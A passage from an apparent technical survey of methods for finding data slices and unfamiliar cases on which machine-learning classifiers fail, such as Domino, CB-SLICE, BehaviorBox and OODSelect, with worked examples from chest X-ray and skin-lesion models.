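Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(*z*ᵢ | *j*) × P(*y*ᵢ | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^γ

Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of case *i*, *y*ᵢ is its true label, *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction, and *j* indexes the slices. The term P(*z*ᵢ | *j*) is a bell curve in each dimension, so it is high for cases whose embeddings are close to the slice's average. The algorithm calculates how likely each case is to belong to each slice, re-estimates the slices from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values nearly stop changing.

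The weight γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. Suppose the model has labeled a positive scan negative, and the scan could belong to either of two equally large slices, A and B. Based on appearance alone, it is 100 times as likely to come from slice A. In slice A, half the scans are positive, and the model labels half of all the slice's scans negative. In slice B, both figures are 90%. The scan's combination of label and prediction has a probability of 0.25 in slice A and 0.81 in slice B, which is 3.24 times as high. At γ = 0, only appearance counts, and the scan has a 99% chance of belonging to slice A. At γ = 1, the chance is still 97%. At γ = 10, the value used in the paper, the factor of 3.24 becomes 3.24¹⁰, or about 127,000, and the scan is almost certainly assigned to slice B.

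A high γ therefore produces slices dominated by one kind of error, though their members may have little else in common. If γ is low, the cases in each slice look similar, but the model may perform well on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does not underperform on them.

Domino fits 25 slices. At the start, nearly all the cases in each slice have the same one of four outcomes: true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. After fitting, Domino ranks the slices by the absolute difference between each class's share of the predictions and its share of the true labels in the slice, summed over all classes.

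This ranking can be misleading when the model is guessing. In the hidden slice of 500 scans, half are positive and the model flags half at random. The mix of labels therefore matches the mix of predictions, and the whole slice would score 0, the same as a slice on which the model is always right. Domino could still find the fault, because its starting point and the high γ tend to split such a slice into four groups of about 125 scans each. The missed positives and the false alarms would form two of these groups, and each would get the maximum score of 2. But the analyst would then see two groups on which the model is always wrong instead of a single slice on which it guesses. To measure the model's performance on that slice, the analyst has to collect all the scans that look like those in the two groups, whatever their labels and predictions.

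### Grouping by class, by loss or by cause

An earlier method, GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020), compresses the embeddings and clusters each class separately, according to Eyuboglu and colleagues. This suits a search for subtypes of a disease that share one coarse label. But a cluster of positives gives only a sensitivity, which has no chance level by itself, so the analyst needs comparable negatives before concluding that the model is guessing.

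Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, searches the embeddings for the round, soft-edged region with the highest average loss, rather than dividing up the whole dataset. Loss does not distinguish a missed positive from a false alarm. This helps in a search for chance-level performance, because a region where the model guesses can stay in one slice even if it contains both types of error. Eyuboglu and colleagues see it as a drawback, because a slice with one type of error is easier to interpret. The region must also have a minimum size, which can hide small slices. Spotlight's developers recommend 2% of the data, or about 200 scans in a set of 10,000. If a slice at chance has only 100 scans, and another 100 with the usual error rate of 8% fill up the region, the region's error rate will be 29%, not 50%.

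Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, look for errors that share a cause in the training data. They start from influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test case would change if the developer left out one training case and trained the model again. The estimate is

*I*(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *z*′ is the training case, *z* is the test case, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. In principle, two test cases have the same cause if every training case influences them equally. Comparing them this way would take a list as long as the training set, so Wang and colleagues compress it to about 100 numbers, which they call an influence embedding. They then apply *k*-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each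 case to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats.

The method needs no weight like γ. In a simplified version that uses only the model's last layer, the similarity of two cases is

(*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) × *x*·*x*′

where *y* is the true label written as a list of zeros and a one, *p* is the list of predicted probabilities, and *x* is the model's internal representation of the case. The first factor compares the errors and the second compares the cases as the model represents them. For two false alarms, each made with 90% confidence, the first factor is 1.62. For a false alarm and an equally confident miss, it is −1.62. So this method, too, would tend to split a slice on which the model guesses, even if all its images look alike.

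In one variant, the user gives a rule, such as "accuracy below 60% and more than 100 cases", instead of the number of slices. The algorithm keeps dividing the data until a group satisfies the rule or becomes too small. Wang and colleagues' method can also list the training cases that most increased the loss on a slice, which may point to the source of the fault. But it needs the model's parameters and training data. Domino needs only predictions and labelled cases, so a hospital could use it on a product whose internals are secret.

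### CB-SLICE and CAPRA

Two methods from 2026 build slices from properties that already have names. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. When such a model gets a label wrong, it has either predicted a concept incorrectly or predicted the wrong label from correct concepts.

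CB-SLICE starts with the cases the model misclassified. For each concept, it sets the value to "present" and then to "absent" and measures how much the predicted label changes, weighting the two changes by the model's probabilities for the concept. It keeps the concepts that matter most for each class and clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. Two extra terms favor slices whose members share both true and predicted concepts. CB-SLICE then alters the concepts again to find which most affect whether a case belongs to a slice, and uses those as the slice's keywords.

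One experiment used photographs of birds in which the background, land or water, was a known shortcut. In one slice of land birds mistaken for waterbirds, the errors came mainly from the model wrongly predicting "medium size", a concept that applied to waterbirds about 94% of the time. In a slice of faces of men with blond hair, who were rare in the training data, the model predicted the concepts correctly but got the sex wrong.

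CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so the model's accuracy in every slice is zero. To find out whether the model is no better than chance, the analyst has to add the correctly classified cases that match the slice's keywords. CB-SLICE also needs labelled concepts and a concept bottleneck model. If the deployed model is another kind, the slices may describe the errors of a substitute model, though developers can build a concept bottleneck on top of an existing network.

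*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, which is useful when only a few cases have recorded attributes. Separate classifiers guess attributes such as age band, sex, camera or image quality from each image, and CAPRA uses the few cases with recorded attributes to correct the guesses. The corrected probability of each value is a weighted average of the classifier's rescaled probability and an estimate of how often that value was the true one when the classifier made the same guess. The analyst can then compare the model's performance across the guessed attributes. On photographs of the retina, having recorded attributes for about 5% of the data gave most of the benefit. The largest gap there was 18 points of balanced accuracy, between age bands. For skin lesions, the gap between body sites was 50 points, but a group could contain as few as 20 images.

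CAPRA is closer to a search over recorded attributes than to Domino, because its groups come from a fixed list. It would reveal the faulty scans with cables only if someone had put cables on the list and labelled some examples. Errors in detecting an attribute also distort the accuracy measured for its group, especially when the attribute is rare. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of the 500 scans with cables and wrongly detects a cable in 5% of the other 9,500. The group then has 400 scans with cables and 475 without, and the triage model's accuracy on it is 73%, although the model does no better than chance on the scans with cables. If the classifier's false alarm rate were 1%, the model's accuracy on the group would be 58%.

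### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues tried a version of Domino on their enlarged-heart model, using 223,228 X-rays from the public CheXpert Plus dataset. They trained the model on 178,684 images, fitted the groups on 22,263 and measured performance on the remaining 22,281. For the embeddings, they used CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million ordinary images and their captions. They left the true labels out of Domino's formula, so they could assign new images to groups without knowing the diagnosis. This also meant that the clustering could not take into account which images the model had misclassified.

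They set the number of groups to 15. The groups, named A0 to A14, contained between 223 and 4,354 test images each. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex, race and the presence of other conditions. The table shows seven of the 15 groups.

| Group | What its images had in common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
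|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Pacemakers, positive predictions, beam entering from the back | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, support devices, positive predictions | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A14 | Support devices | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
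| A7 | Beam entering from the back | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| All images | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Much of the difference in accuracy came from A5. Without it, the range would be 0.76 to 0.92, hardly wider than the range for recorded attributes. A5 was the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. A10 had the second-lowest accuracy, but its balanced accuracy of 0.76 was better than the 0.70 for all images. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across recorded attributes. But grouping images partly by the model's predictions would spread out the sensitivities even if the model were equally good on every kind of image.

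Bissoto and colleagues described each group by comparing how common each recorded attribute was inside and outside it. For categories, they measured the difference with Cohen's *h*, which is 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. They kept statistically significant differences of at least 0.3 in either direction. For example, *h* is about 0.3 when the shares are 65% inside the group and 50% outside, or 6% and 1%. The direction of the X-ray beam and the view (front or side) were most strongly associated with the groups. Sex was mildly associated with five groups, and fluid in the lungs was linked to seven.

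The recorded attributes did not explain the model's performance on some groups. A6 had no strong association with any of them, yet the model found only 22% of its enlarged hearts. A1 and A13 both consisted of side views and had similar profiles, but the model's accuracy was 0.91 on A1 and 0.85 on A13. A4 and A14 both had many support devices, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 on A4 and 0.15 on A14. This last comparison is less certain because the interval for A4 was about 0.21 to 0.57. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that unrecorded factors, such as the patient's position, may be responsible, and that a specialist should look at the images.

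They also tested the search on faults they had planted. They added a pattern of bright vertical lines to some X-rays and a hospital tag to the corner of some. In the training data, each mark appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others, so the model could use the marks as shortcuts. In the test data, the marks were equally common in both classes. The search had no information about the marks, but it separated all four combinations of them and revealed the resulting differences in accuracy. An audit that used records of only the vertical lines missed the much larger gap due to the hospital tag. This was an easy test because the marks were conspicuous and strongly affected the model, so it is weak evidence of how well the search would find a subtle fault.

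Finally, Bissoto and colleagues used A10 to try to repair the model. Many of its images showed pacemakers, which suggested the model was using pacemakers as a clue. They retrained it with group DRO, a method that minimises the error of the worst group, and defined the groups only by whether an image belonged to A10. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But pacemaker labels existed for only 200 test images, so the standard error of each figure must be at least three points. Testing both models on the same images removes some of that noise, but the gain could still be due to chance.

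### Why A5 looks worse than it may be

A5's balanced accuracy of 0.50 proves little, because the model flagged nearly every image in the group, and even an excellent model has a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on the cases it flags. Suppose an algorithm sorts 10,000 scans, half of them positive, by the predictions of a triage model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 5,000 scans the model flags, 4,500 are positive, but its balanced accuracy is 0.50 on the flagged scans and 0.50 on the scans it cleared.

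With γ = 10, the search comes close to sorting images in this way. If the model calls 95% of one group positive and 10% of another, a positive prediction favours the first group by a factor of 9.5¹⁰, or about six billion. Only a very distinctive appearance can outweigh that, as it did for some flagged images, which ended up in groups such as A9 and A10.

Selecting flagged images also lowers the AUROC, because it removes the negatives that the model ranks most easily, so the AUROC of 0.67 is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the scores of positive and negative images follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.86. If we set the threshold for a sensitivity of 47%, the specificity is 95%, close to the real model's 94%. The real model's overall results imply that about 15% of the images are positive. The table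 compares all the images above the threshold in this hypothetical model with the images in A5.

| | All flagged images, imaginary model | A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart | 60% | 61% |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.67 (interval 0.64–0.70) |

A5 therefore looks much like an ordinary sample of the images that the model flags. Its low figures mostly reflect a weakness of the whole model, which is wrong about 40% of the time when it reports an enlarged heart. The model could still have a fault specific to A5. Bissoto and colleagues describe its confidence there as inflated and report that no recorded factor explains this. To test for such a fault, an analyst could take images with the same score inside and outside A5 and check whether enlarged hearts are less common inside. The analyst could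 also group the images by appearance alone and measure the balanced accuracy in each group.

Group A0 needs the same care. Sensitivity was only 10% in this group of men with a high body mass index, but the group had just about 30 positive images. Across all 711 images of morbidly obese patients, sensitivity was 47%, the same as for the whole test set. The images in A0 may share some property, besides the patients' sex and body mass index, that makes enlarged hearts hard to detect. Alternatively, the clustering may have put the flagged images of similar men in other groups and left the misses in A0.

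In an earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, the same team (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues) found a more extreme example, a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which a model's accuracy was only 5%. At that accuracy, the model must have labelled at least about 680 of the benign lesions malignant, so this was also largely a group of flagged cases. The differences in accuracy between groups grew as the researchers raised γ, and they chose the highest value they could use before the groups became much less coherent. The size of a reported gap therefore depends partly on γ, and reporting the gap at γ = 0 as well would help.

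### What the encoder changes

An encoder can separate images only by features that its embeddings represent. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to do poorly on specialised images such as X-rays, because it learned from ordinary pictures. Bissoto and colleagues tested this by repeating their search with BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on 15 million biomedical images and their captions. Accuracy across the groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.94, similar to the range with CLIP. Four of the 15 BiomedCLIP groups were linked to lung diseases, whereas none of the CLIP groups were. BiomedCLIP also produced a group of older patients in which the model's sensitivity was 17%, but no group linked to body mass index. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that this may be because medical reports mention age more often than body mass index.

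Both encoders produced a group with many pacemakers, which makes that group more credible. Both also produced a group of positive predictions with an accuracy of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.67. This agreement is weaker evidence because both searches used the same predictions, which define the group.

A third option is to take the embeddings from the model under test. These can reveal a shortcut, because a model that relies on chest drains must represent them in some form. In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, such embeddings nearly matched the best outside encoders when the fault was a shortcut, but did worse when the fault came from rare cases or wrong labels. A model that has never learned to distinguish two kinds of tumour may give them the same embedding, and then no clustering algorithm can separate them. Running the search with both the model's own embeddings and those from at least one outside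 encoder seems worth the small extra effort.

### Language models

When a language model chooses from a fixed set of answers, the same methods work with little change. The analyst embeds each question, marks the model's answer right or wrong, and looks for groups of similar questions with many errors. Embedding only the question is safer, because the groups then do not depend on the model's answer.

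Free text is harder because there may be no single correct answer. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two language models on text that people have already written. It groups individual words in context, such as "were" in "if you were". For each word, it compares the probabilities the two models gave it based on the preceding text, rather than marking either model right or wrong.

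BehaviorBox represents each word by 770 numbers: 768 from an encoder and the two models' probabilities. Two numbers would have little influence among so many, as the loss did in early image searches, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up until they make up 70% of the total magnitude. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each word's numbers as a combination of about 50 features, chosen from 3,000 it has learned. A word can therefore belong to several slices, unlike in *k*-means, which assigns each case to one group. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects up to 50 of the words with the highest values. It keeps the feature if the models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than 2.7. Another language model then labels each slice and rejects those that don't make sense.

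Tjuatja and Neubig applied BehaviorBox to about 80 million words and several versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two older families of open models. The usual summary measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The chat version of the smaller Llama model was worse on average, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9 for the basic version, but it was better in 17 of the 26 slices that BehaviorBox found, including many related to storytelling style. BehaviorBox found the most distinct slices when comparing models from different families, even though their perplexities were almost equal. Some of the differences also appeared when the models wrote freely. Tjuatja and Neubig predicted which of two models would more often use each of eight strings, such as tabs or commas, and found significant differences in the predicted direction for six.

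A slice from BehaviorBox shows where one model is worse than another, but both models could do very well or very badly on it, so it doesn't show whether either is at chance. For predicting words, a natural chance level is the score from assigning each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language, regardless of context. Frequencies within the slice would not work because many slices consist of a single word, such as "were", and always guessing that word would be right every time.

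Complete answers to open questions have no simple chance level. Random text would almost never be acceptable, so nearly any model beats it. A stock reply is a more useful baseline because it can score well. If a grader accepts "please see a doctor" for 30% of the medical questions in a slice, a model that scores 30% there may not be using the questions at all. Shuffling the model's answers among the questions in the slice and grading them again gives an estimate of this baseline. If the shuffled answers score about as well as the real ones, either the model's answers don't depend on the details of the questions or the grader cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. A person who reads a sample of the answers can usually tell which.

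## Checking sparse and distant cases

A model often does worse on cases unlike its training data, so an analyst can also sort cases by how unfamiliar they are and look for weak slices among the least familiar. A sparse case lies within the range of the training data but has few training examples near it, such as a patient with a rare bone disease. A distant case lies outside that range, such as a scan from a device that none of the training hospitals owned.

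The theory of nearest-neighbour prediction explains why a model may do no better than chance on sparse cases. A nearest-neighbour method predicts a case's label from the *k* most similar training cases. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) uses a critical distance around each case, within which the true probability of each label hardly changes, so neighbours inside that distance are a good guide. If only two or three training cases lie that close, the method must either rely on those few labels, which may be unrepresentative, or include more distant cases with a different answer. A neural network works differently but has the same shortage of examples.

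On a distant case, the model applies a rule where nobody has checked that it holds. *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, tested a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna on images from Barcelona, and the model's sensitivity to melanoma fell from 45% to 19%. A chest X-ray model from the same study, trained on Chinese children, kept a sensitivity of 99% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, but its specificity was only 59%. Its AUROC there was still 0.95, so a new decision threshold would probably fix most of that problem.

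A model may give the same answer for every input that is far enough from its training data. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) describes genome classifiers that were given random DNA sequences, or sequences from bacteria and humans. The farther these sequences were from the training data, the more often the classifiers answered "Adeno", one of their classes. These sequences had no correct class, but a two-class model that gave the same answer for every scan from a new hospital would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

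### Sorting cases by distance

The check needs the training cases and a set of labelled cases that the model was not trained on. The analyst first turns every case into a list of numbers, either its recorded attributes or an embedding. Attributes need a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distances. Analysts usually subtract each attribute's training mean and divide by its training standard deviation.

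The analyst then measures the distance from each labelled case to its *k*-th nearest training case, with *k* at perhaps 5 or 10. The next step is to sort the cases into bands by that distance and plot each band's balanced accuracy with its interval.

The choice of *k* matters because one odd training case can make a whole region look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) points out that the distance to the nearest training case is the same whether that case is alone or surrounded by hundreds of others. It recommends also counting the training cases within a cut-off distance. Measuring the distances to the nearest and tenth-nearest training cases gives similar information. A case is sparse if the nearest is close but the tenth is far away, and distant if even the nearest is far away.

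Analysts can use the training data to define "far". Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, divide the distance to the nearest training case by the average distance between training cases. They calculate the same index for every training case, but measure only to cases in other cross-validation folds (the parts into which developers split the training data for testing). If the folds keep each patient's images together, a patient's second X-ray can't count as the nearest case to the first. According to *waywiser* (2023), another mapping package, Meyer and Pebesma's cut-off is the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. *Explainable Machine Learning for Punching Shear and Post-Failure Integrity*, a structural engineering study, instead averages the distances to the five nearest training cases and sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile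 of the training values. Both cut-offs are conventions and don't mark a point at which predictions become useless, so the analyst still has to measure performance in each band.

### Too few cases in the farthest band

Suppose the analyst sorts the 10,000 scans from the triage example into four bands, each with as many positives as negatives, so that accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

| Distance to the training data | Scans | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
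|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 50% | 5,000 | 94% | 93–95% |
| Next 40% | 4,000 | 88% | 87–89% |
| Next 9% | 900 | 80% | 77–82% |
| Farthest 1% | 100 | 58% | 48–67% |

Performance clearly falls with distance, but the last band is too small to show whether the model does better than chance there. With 100 cases and a true accuracy of 50%, the interval extends about 10 points either way. If only 10 of those cases were positive, the interval for balanced accuracy would extend about 16 points either way, because sensitivity would be estimated from those 10 scans.

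The remedy is to deliberately collect and label more cases from the far bands. Measuring distance doesn't require a label, so the analyst can measure it for every scan in the archive, pick out those in the farthest band, and send a random sample of them to experts to label. About 300 labelled scans would distinguish a true accuracy of 58% from 50% four times out of five. With 1,000, the interval would shrink to three points either way. Labelling scans at random until 1,000 fell in the farthest band would take about 100,000 labels.

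The sample has to be random within the band. If experts label only the scans on which the model looks doubtful, the model's accuracy in that band will seem lower than it is. The enlarged test set also no longer has the hospital's usual mix of scans. If the analyst replaced the 100 farthest scans with 1,000 and the model was right on 58% of them, the raw accuracy of the whole set would drop from 90% to 87% even though the model had not changed. Weighting each band's accuracy by its share of the hospital's usual scans corrects this.

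A band can also mix very different cases. An accuracy of 58% on 100 scans could come from 80 scans on which the model performs at chance (50%) and 20 on which it is right 90% of the time. The analyst can divide a weak band further, for example by scanner or by clustering the embeddings, but each part needs enough labels of its own.

### When distance tracks performance

Distance is a useful guide only if it measures the differences that matter for the task. In *CaliPPer*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a target such as a fragment of a virus. These models are known to fail on new targets. An earlier benchmark found no correlation between their performance and a simple measure of distance, the average number of edits needed to turn one protein sequence into another (|*r*| below 0.1).

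Zheng and colleagues combined the distances for all the protein chains, giving more weight to the chains whose distances were most informative. For the five models of T-cell receptors, the correlation between distance and AUPRC (also called average precision) averaged 0.87 in magnitude, compared with 0.43 when they used the edit distance for one chain. All ten models did worse as distance grew, and approached chance at far distances. For the five antibody models, the correlations with AUROC were weaker, at 0.28 to 0.58, partly because AUROC varied little between the test sets.

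Zheng and colleagues also fit curves for how the share of positive predictions that are right, and the share of negative predictions that are right, change with distance. If predictions are unrelated to the truth, the two shares add up to 1. Where the sum falls below 1, the model is worse than chance, and their method reverses its predictions. This and milder corrections improved the AUROC in 22 of 30 tests on separate data, by as much as 0.20. They did not improve it in the other eight, so anyone using such a correction should first test it on their own labelled cases.

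*A Leakage-Aware Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Deep Eutectic Solvent* tested models that predict the properties of certain liquid mixtures. Errors in density and surface tension generally grew from the nearest quarter of cases to the farthest. Errors in conductivity followed no regular pattern, probably because conductivity depends strongly on temperature, which the distance measure did not capture well. A flat plot of performance against distance may therefore mean that the model works as well on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, or that the analyst chose the wrong distance measure, so it makes sense to make the plot with at least two measures.

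### Other ways to score unfamiliarity

A density model learns what the training data look like as a whole and scores how unusual a new case would be among them. A common version assumes that each class forms an elliptical cloud of embeddings and measures how far a case lies from the nearest cloud. If *h* is the case's embedding, *μ*_c the average for class *c*, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the embeddings spread, the squared distance is

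min_c (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary less.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses each case and then tries to reconstruct it, serves a similar purpose. It usually does badly on cases unlike its training data. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) used one to study a model that three Dutch hospitals use when deciding whether a patient can leave intensive care. The model predicts whether the patient will die or return within a week. Every version of the model did worse on patients above the 99th percentile of unfamiliarity. If these were the top 1% of the 15,328 patients at the test hospital, there were about 150 of them, and about nine would have died or returned, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

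A third approach is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) average the class probabilities from a group of networks and calculate the entropy of the result, −Σ *p* log *p*. The entropy is zero if all the networks confidently give the same answer and highest if the averaged probabilities are equal for every class. They calculate it repeatedly during training and use the mean as the image's score. On three new collections of photographs with the same ten classes as the original, accuracy was 57–71%, compared with 83% on the original, and most of the extra errors were on images with high scores.

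The easiest score to compute is the model's own confidence, usually the highest probability it gives to any class. It needs no training data or second model. But confidence is a poor safeguard when someone is searching for cases that score well. *PROFIS*, a system for designing drug molecules, searches for molecules that a classifier confidently labels as active, so nearly everything it finds has high confidence. It therefore checks each molecule's similarity to the three nearest training molecules instead.

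### How well the scores predict errors

On familiar data, the model's confidence predicts errors best. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how well five scores separated the network's 708 errors from its 9,292 correct answers.

| Score | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.923 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.923 |
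| Distance to the centre of the predicted class | 0.822 |
| Highest probability and entropy combined | 0.924 |
| All three combined | 0.881 |

Adding distance made the combined score worse. Gogulapati trained one model once, used a deliberately simple distance measure, and included no unfamiliar images, so the result is not evidence about distant cases.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ran a much broader comparison of 22 scores on four image datasets. Scores based on the model's probabilities again predicted ordinary errors best. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the kind of network and on how much the images differed from the training data. With convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as that difference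 grew. With vision transformers, a newer design, the leading scores mostly measured how badly a simplified version of the embeddings reproduced the original.

The unfamiliar images in this benchmark were mostly textures, house numbers, outdoor scenes and the like, which belong to none of the model's classes. The model could not classify them correctly, and the scores only had to separate them from images it had classified correctly. A hospital's distant scans, however, do have correct answers, and the hospital wants to know which scans the model will get wrong. The benchmark is weak evidence that the scores can identify those scans.

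A system that makes ordinary errors and also receives unfamiliar inputs probably needs a separate score for each problem. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report that using two scores this way made classifiers substantially more reliable than any single score did on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. This is compatible with Gogulapati's result, since a distance score adds little when none of the test images are unfamiliar.

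These AUROCs are also averages, so they can hide a weak slice just as overall accuracy can. If 50 of Gogulapati's 708 errors came from a slice where confidence was unrelated to correctness, they would lower the AUROC by only about 0.03. Confidence is least useful on the most harmful slices, where the model's answers are no better than chance but its confidence is high.

### Easy distant cases and hard familiar ones

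A model does not necessarily misclassify unfamiliar cases. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters from their signals, notes that a model may classify a signal from new conditions correctly and get a familiar one wrong if it lies near the boundary between two classes. Similarly, a badly displaced fracture is easy to see on any scanner. The Adelaide hip-fracture model kept an AUROC of 0.98 at Stanford, although its threshold no longer worked there.

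Some unfamiliar cases also have embeddings similar to those of familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and may not represent whatever makes a new kind of input different. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its embeddings of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. On a larger set of photographs, even a classifier trained on labelled embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar inputs could not fully separate the two. An outside encoder may help, as it can in a slice search.

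Disagreement between models fails in a similar way. Models trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. Şimşek and colleagues found that their networks consistently classified some photographs of planes over the sea as ships, and some dogs with pointed ears as cats. These images had some of the lowest disagreement scores in the dataset.

A model can also do badly where training data are plentiful, for example because it learned the wrong rule from them. At two of the hospitals that Dam and colleagues studied, about half of the patients were heart surgery patients. Yet one hospital's model had an AUROC of only 0.66 on the other's heart surgery patients, compared with 0.72 for the local model. A third hospital's model, trained without any such patients, scored 0.64. The researchers suggest that differences in surgical technique and in local rules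 for discharging patients may explain the gap. So a search by distance can miss a weak slice, and finding none far from the training data doesn't rule out one nearby.

### How OODSelect finds subsets where better models do worse

OODSelect, a method from MIT, works without measuring distance. Researchers have often found that the models most accurate on data like their training data (home data) are also the most accurate in a new setting. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether this holds for all of the new data or only on average. If models get some of their accuracy on home data from a shortcut that fails in the new setting, the models that are more accurate on home data should do worse on some of the new cases.

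They first train a large number of models on the home data and record each one's accuracy there. They then run every model on every case from the new setting and note which answers are right. OODSelect looks for a subset of *S* new cases on which accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy at home. Trying every subset is impossible, so it gives each case *j* a weight *s*_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

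corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + *λ*(*S* − Σ *s*_j)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to *S*, and *λ* sets how strictly. Before calculating the correlation, the researchers transform the accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. They use 60% of the models to find the subset and 20% to choose settings, then report the correlation for the remaining 20%, so the reversal has to hold for models not used in the search.

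For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell images with any abnormal finding from images with none, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 71,433 images from a different institution. Across all the MIMIC-CXR images, the correlation between the models' accuracy in the original setting and their accuracy in the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60. Elsewhere the paper gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the sign of the correlation is much more certain than its exact size.

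Two controls help interpret this. One replaces the chosen subset with a random subset of the same size, and the other replaces it with the images that the most models got wrong.

| Images in the subset | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
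| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The random subsets keep a strong positive correlation, so taking a smaller sample does not cause the reversal. The subsets of the most misclassified images are a control for whether OODSelect only finds hard cases. If nearly every model gets these images wrong, good and bad models score alike and the correlation is close to zero, as it is for the 1,000 hardest images. At 5,000 and 10,000 images, the correlation for this control is moderately negative, so difficulty may explain a little of the effect, but not correlations near −1. At 55,000 images, the control includes most of the dataset, so its correlation is similar to that of the full dataset.

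Salaudeen and colleagues also repeated the search with one family of network designs and tested the result on another. The correlation changed in strength but not in direction. The share of images without any finding was 39% in the subset and 38% overall, so a different mix of classes does not explain the reversal either. Wrong labels could explain some of the reversal, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, and the test counts this as an error. The control that used the most frequently misclassified images would catch only the wrong labels that nearly all models contradict.

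In a third comparison, the researchers picked the new images farthest from the home data in CLIP's embeddings. The correlation usually stayed positive, and picking images this way never revealed the strong reversals that OODSelect found. On a set of sketches of animals and objects, the correlation was 0.52 for the ten farthest images and −0.48 for the ten that OODSelect chose.

The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of the wildlife photographs from a new location, and 6% of the sketches.

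### What OODSelect cannot tell the owner of one model

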